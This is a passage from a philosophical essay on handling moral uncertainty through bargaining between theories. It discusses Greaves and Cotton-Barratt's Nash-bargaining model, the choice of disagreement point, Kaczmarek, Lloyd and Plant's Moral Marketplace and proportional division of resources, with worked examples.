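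Nash derived his solution from four conditions. Multiplying one party's numbers by a constant doesn't change the result. No available option is a Pareto improvement on the result. Parties in identical positions get identical results, though the version with credences has to relax this condition. Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the result. The last condition is disputable, because removing an option can lower the best result one party could hope for, and that party might then settle for less. Greaves adds that rational parties would reach the same solution under several plausible bargaining procedures.

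Because of the first condition, the rule needs no common unit. If the agent multiplies all of theory 2's numbers by 100, every option's score is multiplied by the same factor, and the ranking stays the same. The rule also avoids the problem of counting theories. Since *x^0.4 × x^0.5 = x^0.9*, two identical versions of utilitarianism with credences of 0.4 and 0.5 have the same effect as one version with a credence of 0.9.

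Taking logarithms shows how the rule differs from MEC:

*log N(A) = p₁ log(CW₁(A) − d₁) + p₂ log(CW₂(A) − d₂) + … + pₙ log(CWₙ(A) − dₙ)*

Maximising the product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains, because a larger product has a larger logarithm. Raising a theory's gain from 1 to 2 adds as much to its logarithm as raising it from 50 to 100, so the rule gives high priority to theories that would otherwise gain very little.

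This makes the rule favour compromises. Suppose A is worth 1 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2, C is worth 0 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2, and B is worth 0.7 on both. If disagreement is worth 0 on both theories, the bargainers choose B for certain whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. MEC picks B over the same range if these numbers are on a shared scale. But at a credence of 0.8 in theory 1, MEC picks A, while the Nash solution is a lottery that gives B a probability of two thirds and A a probability of one third.

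### Where the bargaining starts

If a union and a firm fail to agree, what happens next is a matter of fact. But moral theories bargain only metaphorically, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt remark that no empirical fact obviously settles what would happen if the theories disagreed. The agent has to choose the disagreement point (the outcome if bargaining fails) so that the bargaining rule gives good advice.

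They consider three kinds of disagreement point. The first is the anti-utopia point, where each theory's value is the lowest it assigns to any available option, or to any option on the Pareto frontier. The second is the random dictator, a lottery over the options the theories rank highest. The third is a point that doesn't depend on the values of the options, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds. Kaczmarek and colleagues add a starting point based on each theory's share of the agent's resources.

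The diner's order depends heavily on this choice. Steak, omelette and lentils are again worth 2, 1 and 0 if eating meat is fine (credence 0.6) and −100, −10 and 0 if it is gravely wrong (0.4). Suppose that going home hungry is worth −3 on the first view and −1 on the second. The Nash solution then gives these results:

| Disagreement point | Value if meat is fine | Value if meat is gravely wrong | What she orders |
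|---|---|---|---|
| Worst dish on each view | 0 | −100 | Omelette (probability 0.80) or steak (0.20) |
| Random dictator | 1.2 | −60 | Omelette (0.59) or steak (0.41) |
| Going home hungry | −3 | −1 | Lentils |
| Best dish apart from morality | 2 | −100 | Steak |

The last two rows both use an outside disagreement point, but their results are opposite. If the diner goes hungry when the bargainers fail to agree, the one who thinks meat gravely wrong loses little by refusing any deal with a real chance of meat. If the diner instead eats the steak she prefers, the bargainer who thinks meat is fine already has the best result and no reason to make a deal, so the diner orders the steak however grave the wrong might be.

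If steak and lentils were the only options, the first two disagreement points would both lead to choosing steak with probability 0.6. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that when two theories disagree about two options, bargaining from the anti-utopia point always gives the random dictator's result.

One test for a disagreement point is whether adding an option that ranks poorly on every theory can change the result. Abdullah's cash, leaflet, disease and rat research projects are worth 10, 20, 15 and −50 if all species count, and 10, 0, 9 and 0 if only humans do. The anti-utopia point combines the worst available value under each theory, so without the rat research it is (10, 0). The product of the gains over that point is then 5 × 9 = 45 for the disease project and 0 for cash. (With equal credences, leaving out the exponents doesn't affect the ranking.) Including the rat research lowers the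 anti-utopia point to (−50, 0), and cash then beats the disease project by 60 × 10 = 600 to 65 × 9 = 585.

For this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst values only from the Pareto frontier, which excludes the rat research. The rat research doesn't affect the random dictator point either. But an option on the frontier can still change the result. If the fifth applicant's scheme (−50 if all species count, 10.1 if only humans do) replaces the rat research, the result switches to cash under either disagreement point.

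### When doing nothing is the fallback

A simpler case shows what happens if inaction is the disagreement point. An agent has a credence of 0.6 in theory 1 and 0.4 in theory 2. Option A is worth 10 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2, while option B is worth 0 on theory 1 and 10 on theory 2. The agent can also choose a lottery between A and B. If A has probability *q*, the lottery is worth 10*q* on theory 1 and 10(1 − *q*) on theory 2, so the two values add up to 10.

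The Nash solution gives each theory what it would get from doing nothing, then divides the remainder in proportion to credence. If the total is 10, credence in theory 1 is 0.6, and doing nothing is worth *d₁* under theory 1 and *d₂* under theory 2, then theory 1 gets *d₁* + 0.6 × (10 − *d₁* − *d₂*).

| Value of doing nothing | Left to divide | Theory 1 gets | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on both theories | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
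| 4 on theory 1, 0 on theory 2 | 6 | 4 + 3.6 = 7.6 | 0.76 |
| 0 on theory 1, 4 on theory 2 | 6 | 0 + 3.6 = 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 0 on theory 1, 10 on theory 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The first row matches the random dictator. In the third, the agent takes theory 2's preferred option 64% of the time, although she thinks theory 2 is less likely to be true. In the first three rows, both theories rank the final lottery above doing nothing. Her credences and the values of A and B are the same in every row, so the value of doing nothing determines how often she does A, even though she never does nothing.

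Choosing inaction as the fallback therefore favours theories on which inaction scores highly. The effect is stronger for less credible theories. Each extra point that doing nothing is worth on theory 2 lowers the probability of A by 0.06, while each extra point on theory 1 raises it by only 0.04. In the last row, no option is better than doing nothing on theory 2, so that theory's bargainer rejects any deal that gives A any probability, and would do so even if the agent's credence in theory 2 were only 0.01.

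When the choice is whether to act, this gives a veto to any theory that forbids acting. In George's case, doing nothing is already the best result for the theory that forbids pushing him in front of the trolley, so the agent leaves him alone. Most people want this verdict when she is 90% confident in that theory. But she would also have to leave him alone if she were 99% confident that she should push him and the trolley were about to kill a thousand people.

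Doing nothing can also be a reasonable compromise when it has no special role. Suppose that, in the case with A and B, doing nothing is worth 5 on theory 1 and 7 on theory 2. If it is the fallback, the agent does nothing, because no lottery is better than that on one theory without being worse on the other. If it is an ordinary option and bargaining starts from (0, 0), she does nothing with probability 0.8 and A with probability 0.2. Making it the fallback therefore raises the probability that she does nothing by only 0.2.

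An advantage of this fallback is that it gives each theory a way to measure how much is at stake, which the anti-utopia point and the random dictator cannot do when there are only two options. If the diner must choose between steak and lentils, she orders lentils if eating steak is a hundred times as bad as going hungry on the second view, and steak if it is only a tenth as bad. This requires no comparison between the two views, since each is compared only with its own evaluation of hunger.

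One argument for using hunger as the baseline is that the diner would go hungry if she couldn't make up her mind. She might, but people who cannot decide often do what they usually do, which for her may be to order steak. Another argument is that an agent should leave things alone unless every theory accepts a change. This is a substantive moral claim that some theories reject. A theory that accepts it already ranks inaction highly, so making inaction the fallback counts the same consideration twice.

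### How an unlikely theory can still win

The Nash solution is less prone to fanaticism than MEC. Heiyau's one-in-a-million credence that insects are sentient has the same effect however many insects there are, since multiplying that theory's numbers by a billion doesn't change the result. Even so, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a theory with very low credence can get exactly what it wants if the disagreement point is bad enough for the other theory. Suppose theory 1 favours plan 1 and theory 2 favours plan 2. The bargainers choose plan 2 for certain if:

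*p₂ / p₁ > [CW₁(plan 1) − CW₁(plan 2)] / [CW₁(plan 2) − d₁] × [CW₂(plan 2) − d₂] / [CW₂(plan 2) − CW₂(plan 1)]*

The right-hand side is small when disagreement would be disastrous according to theory 1, or almost as good as plan 2 according to theory 2.

For example, an official might have two plans for stopping an epidemic and a credence of 0.99 in theory 1. On that theory, plan 1 is better than plan 2 by 10, and doing nothing is worse than plan 2 by 1,000. On theory 2, plan 2 is better than plan 1 by 10, and doing nothing is exactly as bad as plan 1. If doing nothing is the fallback, the left-hand side is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, and the right-hand side is 10/1,000 × 10/10 = 0.01. The official should therefore carry out plan 2, even though she is 99% sure it is worse.

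The unlikely theory wins here because failing to agree would be a catastrophe according to the likely theory, whose bargainer will therefore accept almost anything to avoid it. Under MEC, by contrast, a theory dominates because it implies that the stakes are enormous. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether real cases meet their condition, because that depends on the disagreement point. In this example the threat is also empty, since the official has no intention of letting the epidemic spread. That is a strong reason not to use inaction as the fallback when inaction is disastrous according to a likely theory.

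Indifferent theories also cause problems for the rule. Greaves points out that it gives almost no guidance if an agent has any credence in a theory on which every possible outcome is equally good. No option gives that theory a gain, so every product contains a zero. The agent could leave such theories out. But if she then came to think that the options differed by a trillionth of a unit according to one of them, she would have to include it again, with bargaining power equal to her full credence in it, because the size of the units doesn't affect the rule's result.

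### One decision or several

As in the parliament, the result also depends on how many decisions the bargainers settle at once. In a case that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call Two Binary Choices, Jenny can kill one person or let two die. She can also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support local homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. In each cell below, the first number is the value under utilitarianism and the second is the value under common-sense morality.

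| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The theories disagree about both choices, but under each theory one choice matters far more than the other. Under utilitarianism, the choice of cause is worth 19 and the choice about killing is worth 1. Under common-sense morality, these values are reversed.

If Jenny treats this as a single choice among four plans, the bargainers agree that she should let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, whether they start from the anti-utopia point or the random dictator. That plan is worth 9 on each theory. If she treats the two choices separately, neither bargainer has anything to trade, and bargaining from either starting point leads to a fair coin toss for each choice, which has a total expected value of 0 on both theories.

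Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this a problem of small worlds, after a similar difficulty in decision theory. Jenny cannot make all her life's decisions at once, so she needs a smaller model. But the answer depends on which model she uses, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no principled way to choose one. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the natural choice is the set of plans she can decide on now.

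The same feature lets the rule take stakes into account without measuring them in a common unit, because bargainers, like the parliament's delegates, can give way on minor decisions in return for getting their way on major ones.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt thought that MEC had no problem of small worlds, which is right if the theories share a unit. Jenny can then add up the values for each choice separately and reach the same plan as when she considers all four plans together. But MEC does have the problem if she sets the units by equalising the theories' ranges or variances over the options she is considering. When she considers one pair of options at a time, the two theories have equal influence and opposite rankings, so every choice is a tie. When she considers all four plans, letting the two die and funding work on extinction risk is clearly best.

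### Dividing money and tossing coins

Bargaining seems well suited to donors who want to divide their money between causes. Suppose James has a fixed budget to give to a charity that fights poverty, one that helps animals, or both. He has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which the poverty charity does far more good and 0.4 in a theory on which the animal charity does. On both theories, every pound given to the same charity does the same amount of good. Under MEC, he should give everything to one charity unless the two tie. With bargaining from the anti-utopia point, he can give 60% to the poverty charity and 40% to the animal charity.

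The calculation is the same as for A and B, with shares of the budget in place of probabilities. The rule therefore also permits James to hold a lottery in which the first charity gets everything with probability 0.6 and the second gets everything with probability 0.4. Each theory assigns the lottery the same value as the division, so the products are equal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt believe donors would rather divide their money than hold such a lottery, but the rule would not explain that preference.

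The problem is that the rule averages over the facts within each theory before taking the logarithm. It is therefore cautious about options that have low expected value according to a theory, but not about the risk of an outcome that is bad according to that theory.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with two equally likely states of the world, represented here by a coin toss. Option *a* is worth 2 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2 if the coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. Option *b* is worth 2 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2 either way. If the theories have equal credence and a common unit, both options have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5. If the disagreement point is (0, 0), the Nash solution selects *a*, because √(1.5 × 1.5) = 1.5 is more than √(2 × 1), or about 1.41. Yet however the coin lands, *a* is worth 2 on one theory and 1 on the other, just as *b* is.

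Repairing the rule by taking the logarithm of each possible outcome's gain before averaging would interfere with how the theories rank gambles. Suppose an agent is certain of a theory on which a safe option is worth 4 and a gamble has an even chance of being worth 1 or 9. The gamble is better on that theory, with an expected value of 5, but the safe option has the higher average logarithm, so the agent would act against the only theory she believes.

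Greaves has another doubt about this kind of hedging. The wish to hedge seems just as natural when we are unsure which charity is more effective as when we are unsure which moral theory is true, but the Nash solution supports hedging only in the moral case.

The rule can also rank a lottery above every option in it, which MEC never does. If two theories have equal credence and bargaining starts from (0, 0), choosing A or B outright gives a product of 0, while a fair coin toss between them gives √(5 × 5) = 5. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not count this as an objection by itself, because any real alternative to MEC has to violate one of the axioms of expected utility theory. But it is awkward that, once the coin has selected A, an agent who applied the rule again from the same starting point would have to toss again. To reach a decision, she has to stop using the rule after the first toss.

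### From "inferior" to an open question

In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC, because of the problem of small worlds and bargaining's peculiar attitude to risk. They thought the two approaches were equally good at ignoring hopeless options, and that the best argument for bargaining was its resistance to fanaticism. The Global Priorities Institute's page for the paper still shows this earlier conclusion.

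Greaves and Cotton-Barratt published the final version in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024. In the abstract, they present the model as a way to make the parliamentary approach precise, and do not settle whether bargaining or a version of MEC that equalises the theories' scales is better. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote their conclusion that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

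The later verdict is fairer, at least for agents whose theories share no unit. To use MEC, these agents need a procedure for setting the units, and if they base it on the options in front of them, they face the problem of small worlds too. The objection about lotteries counts only against bargaining. So does the lack of a disagreement point, although equalising scales requires a similar choice between ranges and variances, and between present and possible options.

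### What people choose as the best compromise

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt relied on their own judgments about cases. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked US adults, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose between the options favoured by sums and by Nash products. Each participant had passed a chart-reading test that only 646 of 3,239 people passed.

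Participants imagined that a local health department wanted advice on three proposals, each of which would affect three groups of equal size. They were asked which proposal was the "best compromise". The benefits were shorter waiting times, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives. In one scenario, a proposal would cut the average cost of a visit by $101 for two of the groups and by $1 for the third, while another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger sum of benefits (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

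In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. The largest sum and the largest product belonged to different proposals in only 162 of the 19,657 possible scenarios of this kind, and Moore and colleagues used 18 of those 162. They showed some participants a bar chart in which the largest total area marked the largest sum, some a three-dimensional chart in which the largest volume marked the largest product, some both charts, and some neither. Each condition produced 216 responses.

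| Charts shown | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |
| Neither | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |

Random guessing would have given each proposal about 33%. Support for the product was highest among people who saw the chart designed for sums, so the charts did not simply push people towards the rule they illustrated. People who saw no charts may have struggled with the numbers, since only 56 of their 132 responses selected the proposal favoured by both rules in scenarios where the rules agreed, compared with 97 of 132 with the area chart. People also preferred products in a second set of scenarios, with benefits drawn from the whole range between 1 and 101.

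Participants might have just disliked inequality, so Moore and colleagues compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty, of varying size, for unequal benefits. Whenever the two rules gave different answers, participants preferred the product. With penalty weights of 0.2 and 0.3, however, the rules gave the same answer in every scenario tested, so the results fit either a preference for products or a moderate dislike of inequality. Participants also preferred the product to a rule that maximises the benefit to the worst-off group.

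These results give only limited support to bargaining between moral theories. Asking for the best "compromise" encourages people to look for a middle option, and they might answer differently if asked what someone should do. The groups also consisted of people, who can have a claim to fair treatment that theories lack. All the groups were the same size, so the experiment did not test the use of credences as exponents. No proposal was a lottery, so it also did not test the choice between dividing a budget and tossing a coin for it.

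Moore and colleagues also stipulated the disagreement point. That is easy to accept for a health department, because failing to agree on a change would plausibly leave services as they are. A person torn between moral theories has no such obvious disagreement point.

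## Dividing resources in proportion to credence

A donor may have a natural disagreement point after all, because money can be divided. If the advocates of two causes can't agree on how to spend her budget, each can spend part of it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) build a theory on this idea, starting from a case they call Torn Up. Jane is giving away her fortune. On one theory she takes seriously, she should pay for deworming pills for children in distant countries, and on another, she should support soup kitchens in her home town. Kaczmarek et al. think she should give each cause a share of the money equal to her credence in the theory that recommends it, a view they call Proportionality.

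Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that took on the task of giving away billions of dollars for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, adopted a similar policy. It chose to divide its money between several "worldviews", each a mix of moral and factual opinions.

MEC rarely agrees. Suppose Jane has a credence of 0.6 in the first theory, on which a dollar for deworming is worth five times as much as a dollar for soup kitchens. She has 0.4 in the second, on which the ratio is reversed. If she gives *d* per cent of her money to deworming and the two theories share a unit, the values are:

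*First theory: 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d*

*Second theory: d + 5(100 − d) = 500 − 4d*

*Expected choiceworthiness: 0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d*

The proportional split scores 308, and giving everything to deworming scores 340. Each extra per cent for deworming adds 0.8, so under MEC the soup kitchens should get nothing. Apart from ties, MEC would permit the proportional split only if returns to the two charities diminished at exactly the right rate. Diminishing returns are a common reason for spreading donations, but Plant (2022) points out in *Wheeling and dealing* that they apply equally to a donor with no moral doubts.

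### A market between theories

Kaczmarek and colleagues call their rule the Moral Marketplace Theory. Each moral theory has an imaginary representative, who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. She can spend her share as she likes or make a contract with other representatives if she prefers it to acting alone. The disagreement point is the outcome in which every representative spends her own share on whatever her theory ranks highest. If there are deals that would benefit every representative, the Nash solution picks one of them. In the Torn Up case there are no such deals, so Jane gives 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens.

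Two of the three, Plant and Lloyd, had sketched versions of this approach in 2022. Plant described "sub-agents" who receive money and time in proportion to credence, then bargain as friends do over where to eat. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* sets out a more formal market that includes a person's working life. For example, if one theory favours climate research and the other favours donations to global health, the second theory's representative can trade some of her working hours for money to donate.

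Lloyd used a rule called Position Maximin instead of the Nash solution, because the Nash solution excludes theories that don't value a gamble at its expected choiceworthiness. Position Maximin needs only rankings. It considers the outcomes that every representative likes at least as well as disagreement and that allow no Pareto improvement. For each representative, an outcome's score is the fraction of these outcomes, counting itself, that she likes no better than it. The rule picks the outcome whose lowest score is highest. If three representatives rank the outcomes, from best to worst, X, Y, Z; Z, Y, X; and Y, X, Z, then Y wins, because its lowest score is 2/3 and the lowest score of both X and Z is 1/3.

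Starting from divided spending gives different results from starting with inaction. In Torn Up, keeping the money would be worth 0 on both theories. If that were the fallback, the credence-weighted Nash solution of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would allocate 65% of the money to deworming. The difference is modest here, but it grows when one theory's top-ranked project is worse than doing nothing according to another.

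It also differs from starting the bargaining with a lottery for the whole budget. Lloyd imagines a donor with a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours global health and is averse to risk, valuing a share *h* of the budget at √*h*. The donor's other theory favours the climate and is neutral about risk. The health representative would accept a guaranteed 36% in place of a 60% chance of everything, since √0.36 = 0.6. This weakens her bargaining position, so the Nash solution gives her only about half the money. If she owns 60% from the start, she faces no risk that she would give up money to avoid. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share, and it is hard to think of one.

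### When divided spending cancels out

In Torn Up, the two charities don't interfere with each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues contrast this with Procreation, where Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which adding happy people makes the world better, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or bed nets that protect children from malaria. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the fractions of her money that go to each, the values are:

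*Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m*

*Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m*

If each representative spends her half on her favourite programme, the effects cancel out and the result is worth 0 on both theories, the same as wasting the money. Giving everything to nets is worth 3 on both. Yet neither representative would fund nets without a contract, as the utilitarian values show:

| | Other half goes to contraception | Other half goes to nets |
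|---|---|---|
| Her half goes to fertility | 0 | 6.5 |
| Her half goes to nets | −3.5 | 3 |

The utilitarian representative does better by funding fertility whatever the anti-natalist does, and the anti-natalist does better by funding contraception whatever the utilitarian does. Derek Parfit called this an Each-We Dilemma, because each party does what is best by her own standards but together they do worse. A binding contract solves the dilemma. The product of the two gains is (3*m*)² − 100(*f* − *c*)², which is largest when all the money goes to nets.

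With equal credences, using inaction as the fallback would give the same answer, because the two sides' spending cancels out and is worth exactly as much as doing nothing. But if Jane has a credence of 0.9 in total utilitarianism, divided spending is worth 8 on that theory and −8 on anti-natalism, so the utilitarian representative would refuse to put everything into nets for a value of 3. Plant noticed this obstacle, writing that if one side has £1,000 and the other £1, the richer side may prefer to spend its money and let the other slightly counteract it.

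A smaller deal would still help both sides. The Nash solution is for Jane to give about 78% to fertility, 22% to nets and nothing to contraception, which is worth roughly 8.5 and −7.1 to the two sides. If doing nothing were the fallback, the credence-weighted Nash solution would give only 16% to fertility and 84% to nets. The anti-natalist representative could then refuse anything worse than inaction, although Jane is 90% sure that anti-natalism is false. Under the marketplace, the representative can threaten only to spend her own tenth of the money.

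### Choices that cannot be divided

Many choices involve nothing to share out. In Mining Safari, 10 giraffes are trapped in shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B as floodwater rises. The agent can use bricks to block one shaft, which saves all the animals in it and drowns the others. If the agent blocks neither shaft, some of the animals in each survive. Dividing the bricks between the shafts washes debris into both and kills all the animals. The agent gives equal credence to Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much.

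| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks in proportion to credence would be the worst option on both views. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore hold a lottery in which each representative's chance of deciding equals the agent's credence in the theory she represents, and let the representatives make contracts before the draw. Without a contract, the lottery is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. The Nash solution is for both to promise to leave the shafts alone whoever wins, which is worth 16 on Singer's view and 8 on Kagan's.

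Inaction is the choice here on its merits as a compromise, and both sides prefer it to the lottery whenever the credence in Singer's view is between 0.4 and 0.6. If a giraffe's life were worth the same on both views, MEC would instead recommend saving the canaries, by 12.5 to 12.

In Trolley, the case involving George, the representatives have nothing to trade, so the lottery still leaves a 10% chance that the agent pushes him. In the variant without a lottery, as in Bostrom's parliament, she takes the option that would have been most likely to win the lottery once all contracts were in place, so she spares George. If several options tie, she may take any of them.

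The variant fits badly with Proportionality, though. Suppose a donor has ten indivisible grants to make and a credence of 0.6 in one of two theories. Lloyd would hold a separate draw for each grant, so that theory would get six on average. As the grants became smaller and more numerous, the split would approach 60–40. If the donor applied the variant to each grant separately, all ten would go to the more probable theory, and smaller grants would not change that. She would get the proportional result only if she treated the grants as one budget.

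Plant takes a different approach to a case almost identical to the diner's. He rejects both a lottery and a plate with some of each dish, because neither takes account of how much worse eating meat might be. He would have the representatives trade concessions over time. The diner orders the vegetarian dish now, and the representative who thinks meat is fine gets something later, such as more of the diner's time for charity work. The more credible side could insist on the steak, but would then have trouble getting the other side's cooperation when it needed it. This works well for the diner if she will face other decisions that matter according to the two theories.

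### Why credence should confer ownership

Lloyd's argument for ownership starts from scarcity. A surgeon torn between utilitarianism and a duty-based theory might wonder whether to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. If she had plenty of organs, both theories would tell her not to kill the patient. Societies deal with scarcity by giving people property and letting them trade, and Lloyd thinks a morally uncertain person can do the same, since different parts of her pull in different directions. Each theory's representative starts with a fair share of resources, and they all gain by trading.

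The market analogy is weak as a justification for the shares. Unlike people, theories can't have a claim to a fair share of resources. A credence of 0.6 in a theory is also a degree of confidence that the whole theory is true, which doesn't obviously entitle anyone to spend 60% of the money on its behalf. Kaczmarek and colleagues see it as an advantage that their disagreement point comes from the market analogy, whereas Greaves and Cotton-Barratt choose theirs by looking at the results. But giving each representative a share equal to credence already assumes Proportionality, so the analogy explains when to depart from a proportional split but gives little independent reason to start with one.

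That leaves the intuition about cases like Torn Up, which may be a bias. Lloyd reports that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund put four fifths into stocks. They seem to divide money evenly among the funds on the list. Lloyd replies that his intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection far better than any intuition about splitting money under factual uncertainty. This won't persuade someone who lacks the intuition, and it would help to know whether donors still favour a split after they see how much value it loses according to each theory.

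Ownership also affects what the agent has reason to find out. Plant worries about a donor who expects that studying ethics will shift her credences from 0.4 and 0.6 towards equality, since the shift would give one representative property at the other's expense. Lloyd answers that each representative is certain of her own theory and so expects good evidence to favour it. In his example, a compromise is worth 900 on each theory, and each theory's best option is worth 1,000 on that theory. Both representatives would therefore give up anything worth less than 100 to consult an infallible oracle, and 100 is also the limit under MEC. The same answer applies to ordinary study if study tends to lead towards the truth.

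The way the marketplace divides the gains from trade is harder to defend. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the version of the Nash solution without credences as exponents, and say that the difference is unimportant for their purposes. But without the exponents, the division depends on how theories are counted. In the version of Procreation with a credence of 0.9 in total utilitarianism, fertility gets 78%. If Jane splits that theory into two identical versions with 0.45 each, the starting point is unchanged, but the utilitarian gain appears twice in the product and fertility gets 80%. Restoring the exponents would remove this effect, but credence would then count both in the starting shares and in the division of the gains.

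Like other bargaining rules, the marketplace ignores the size of a theory's units. This protects a donor who has a credence of one in a million in a religion on which a particular charity saves souls from eternal damnation. However much a soul is worth on the religious view, she gives that charity a millionth of her money unless she can make a deal. But Lloyd acknowledges that, awkwardly, nothing changes if the agent moves her credence from one theory to a version on which everything matters a hundred times as much.

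He replies that comparisons between theories are impossible. When people say that Laura now thinks stealing from corporations is outrageous, he takes them to mean that she ranks it closer to some benchmark wrong, such as killing, than she used to. That reading is plausible for Laura, but his treatment of two forms of utilitarianism that differ only about animals is less convincing. He argues that the human-only version might attach more importance to human welfare because it counts nothing else. But counting animals as well gives no reason to think a human life matters less.

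### Which decisions belong together

The small-worlds problem, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrated with Jenny's two choices about killing and giving, also arises for the marketplace. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer it with decisionism, the principle that an agent's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can decide now both to let the two die and to fund work on extinction risk, so she should consider her choices together. Hardly anyone can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of her life, so the principle doesn't require one.

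Decisionism makes the boundary less arbitrary, although Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open exactly what someone is able to decide. Decisionism also doesn't prevent bad sequences of choices. In a case from Lloyd, an agent has equal credence in two theories and receives 100 units of a resource now and 100 later. She can spend the first 100 on D or E, and the second 100 on E or F. Each unit spent on D is worth 10 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2, each unit spent on E is worth 2 on both, and each unit spent on F is worth 1 on theory 1 and 10 on theory 2. If the theories' representatives spend their shares separately, the total value is 750 on each theory. If the agent buys only D now and only F later, the total is 1,100 on each.

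An agent who foresees the second choice can choose the better plan from the start. If she doesn't foresee it, under decisionism she divides the first 100 units between D and E, and can then no longer carry out the better plan. One can defend this result by arguing that no rule can use information the agent lacks.

In Lloyd's own solution, the agent asks at each choice what contracts the representatives would have made if she had always had her present evidence and credences. Lloyd wants to free her from the "dead hand" of her past beliefs. But suppose the surprised agent has already bought 50 units of D and 50 of E. With her present evidence, the representatives would have agreed on D first and F later, so she should now spend everything on F. The result is worth 700 on theory 1 and 1,150 on theory 2. Theory 1's representative has made a concession without receiving the favour she made it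 for, and ends up with less than the 750 she could have had without any contract.

Lloyd accepts a similar result when the agent fails to do her part at the first stage. He says theory 1 still determined what was appropriate at that stage, even if she didn't do it. That may settle who deserves criticism, but it is a strange reason to make the outcome worse by the standards of a theory that has half her credence. Decisionism avoids this particular problem because it starts from what she can still do.

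### Latitude in Nets or Wheels

In Nets or Wheels, a man has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car when a malaria charity asks for the money, which would save a child's life. He is confident of a common-sense view on which giving is admirable but optional, though he has some credence in Singer's view that keeping the money is gravely wrong. The case revives the worry that even a slight credence in Singer's view would require him to give. MacAskill and Ord reply that his own interests count as reasons too, but Leora Sung objects that a rule such as MEC may then forbid him to be generous.

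Under the marketplace, Singer's representative has nothing to offer the common-sense representative, who doesn't mind whether the man gives. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that the man may do as he likes with the common-sense share. He must therefore give away at least a tenth if his credence in Singer's view is 0.1, and at least nine tenths if it is 0.9. They regard this as a neat compromise, and the amount he must give does rise with his credence in Singer's view.

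This result depends mostly on the stipulation, though. If the common-sense representative really is indifferent, giving everything is better than giving a tenth on Singer's theory and no worse on hers. It is therefore a Pareto improvement, and one of the Nash solution's conditions rules out any result that leaves such an improvement available. If she instead prefers the car, she will spend her share on it, and giving everything becomes inappropriate. Bargaining doesn't give the man his freedom to choose in either case.

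Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, offer a better explanation of such freedom. They separate the strength with which reasons require an option from the strength with which they justify it, meaning help to make it permissible. Suppose a bystander can stop a trolley from killing five strangers by putting her legs in its path. She has equal credence in Singer's view and in a view on which her right over her own body justifies refusing. On the second view, this right makes refusal permissible unless more than about ten lives are at stake. Averaging the two views gives these strengths:

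| | Requiring strength | Justifying strength |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.5 | 5.25 |
| Rescue | 5 | 5 |

An option is appropriate if its justifying strength is at least as great as the requiring strength of every alternative. She may refuse to rescue the five, because the justifying strength of refusing is 5.25 and the requiring strength of rescuing them is 5. She may also rescue them. If the trolley threatened eight people, the justifying and requiring strengths of rescuing them would both rise to 8, and she would have to do it. By contrast, the minimum donation in Nets or Wheels is a tenth whether the man's savings would save one child or a hundred, and there the freedom the marketplace allows starts to look like a way to avoid duty.

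Kaczmarek and Lloyd's rule also has drawbacks. It needs a common unit between theories, and it can be fanatical in what it permits. Suppose the requiring reasons count strongly against an option on both of an agent's theories, but one of them, with a credence of 0.001, gives the option a justifying strength of 100,000. The option's expected justifying strength is then 100, more than enough to make it appropriate when the alternative has a requiring strength of only 10. Kaczmarek and Lloyd reply that the option would still be much worse than the alternative in terms of requiring reasons. This softens the verdict, but the rule continues to permit the option.

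## What counts as doing nothing

For a bystander who could stop a trolley with her legs, doing nothing clearly means staying where she is. In many decisions, no option so obviously counts as doing nothing, so a rule that gives inaction a special role needs a way to determine which option that is.

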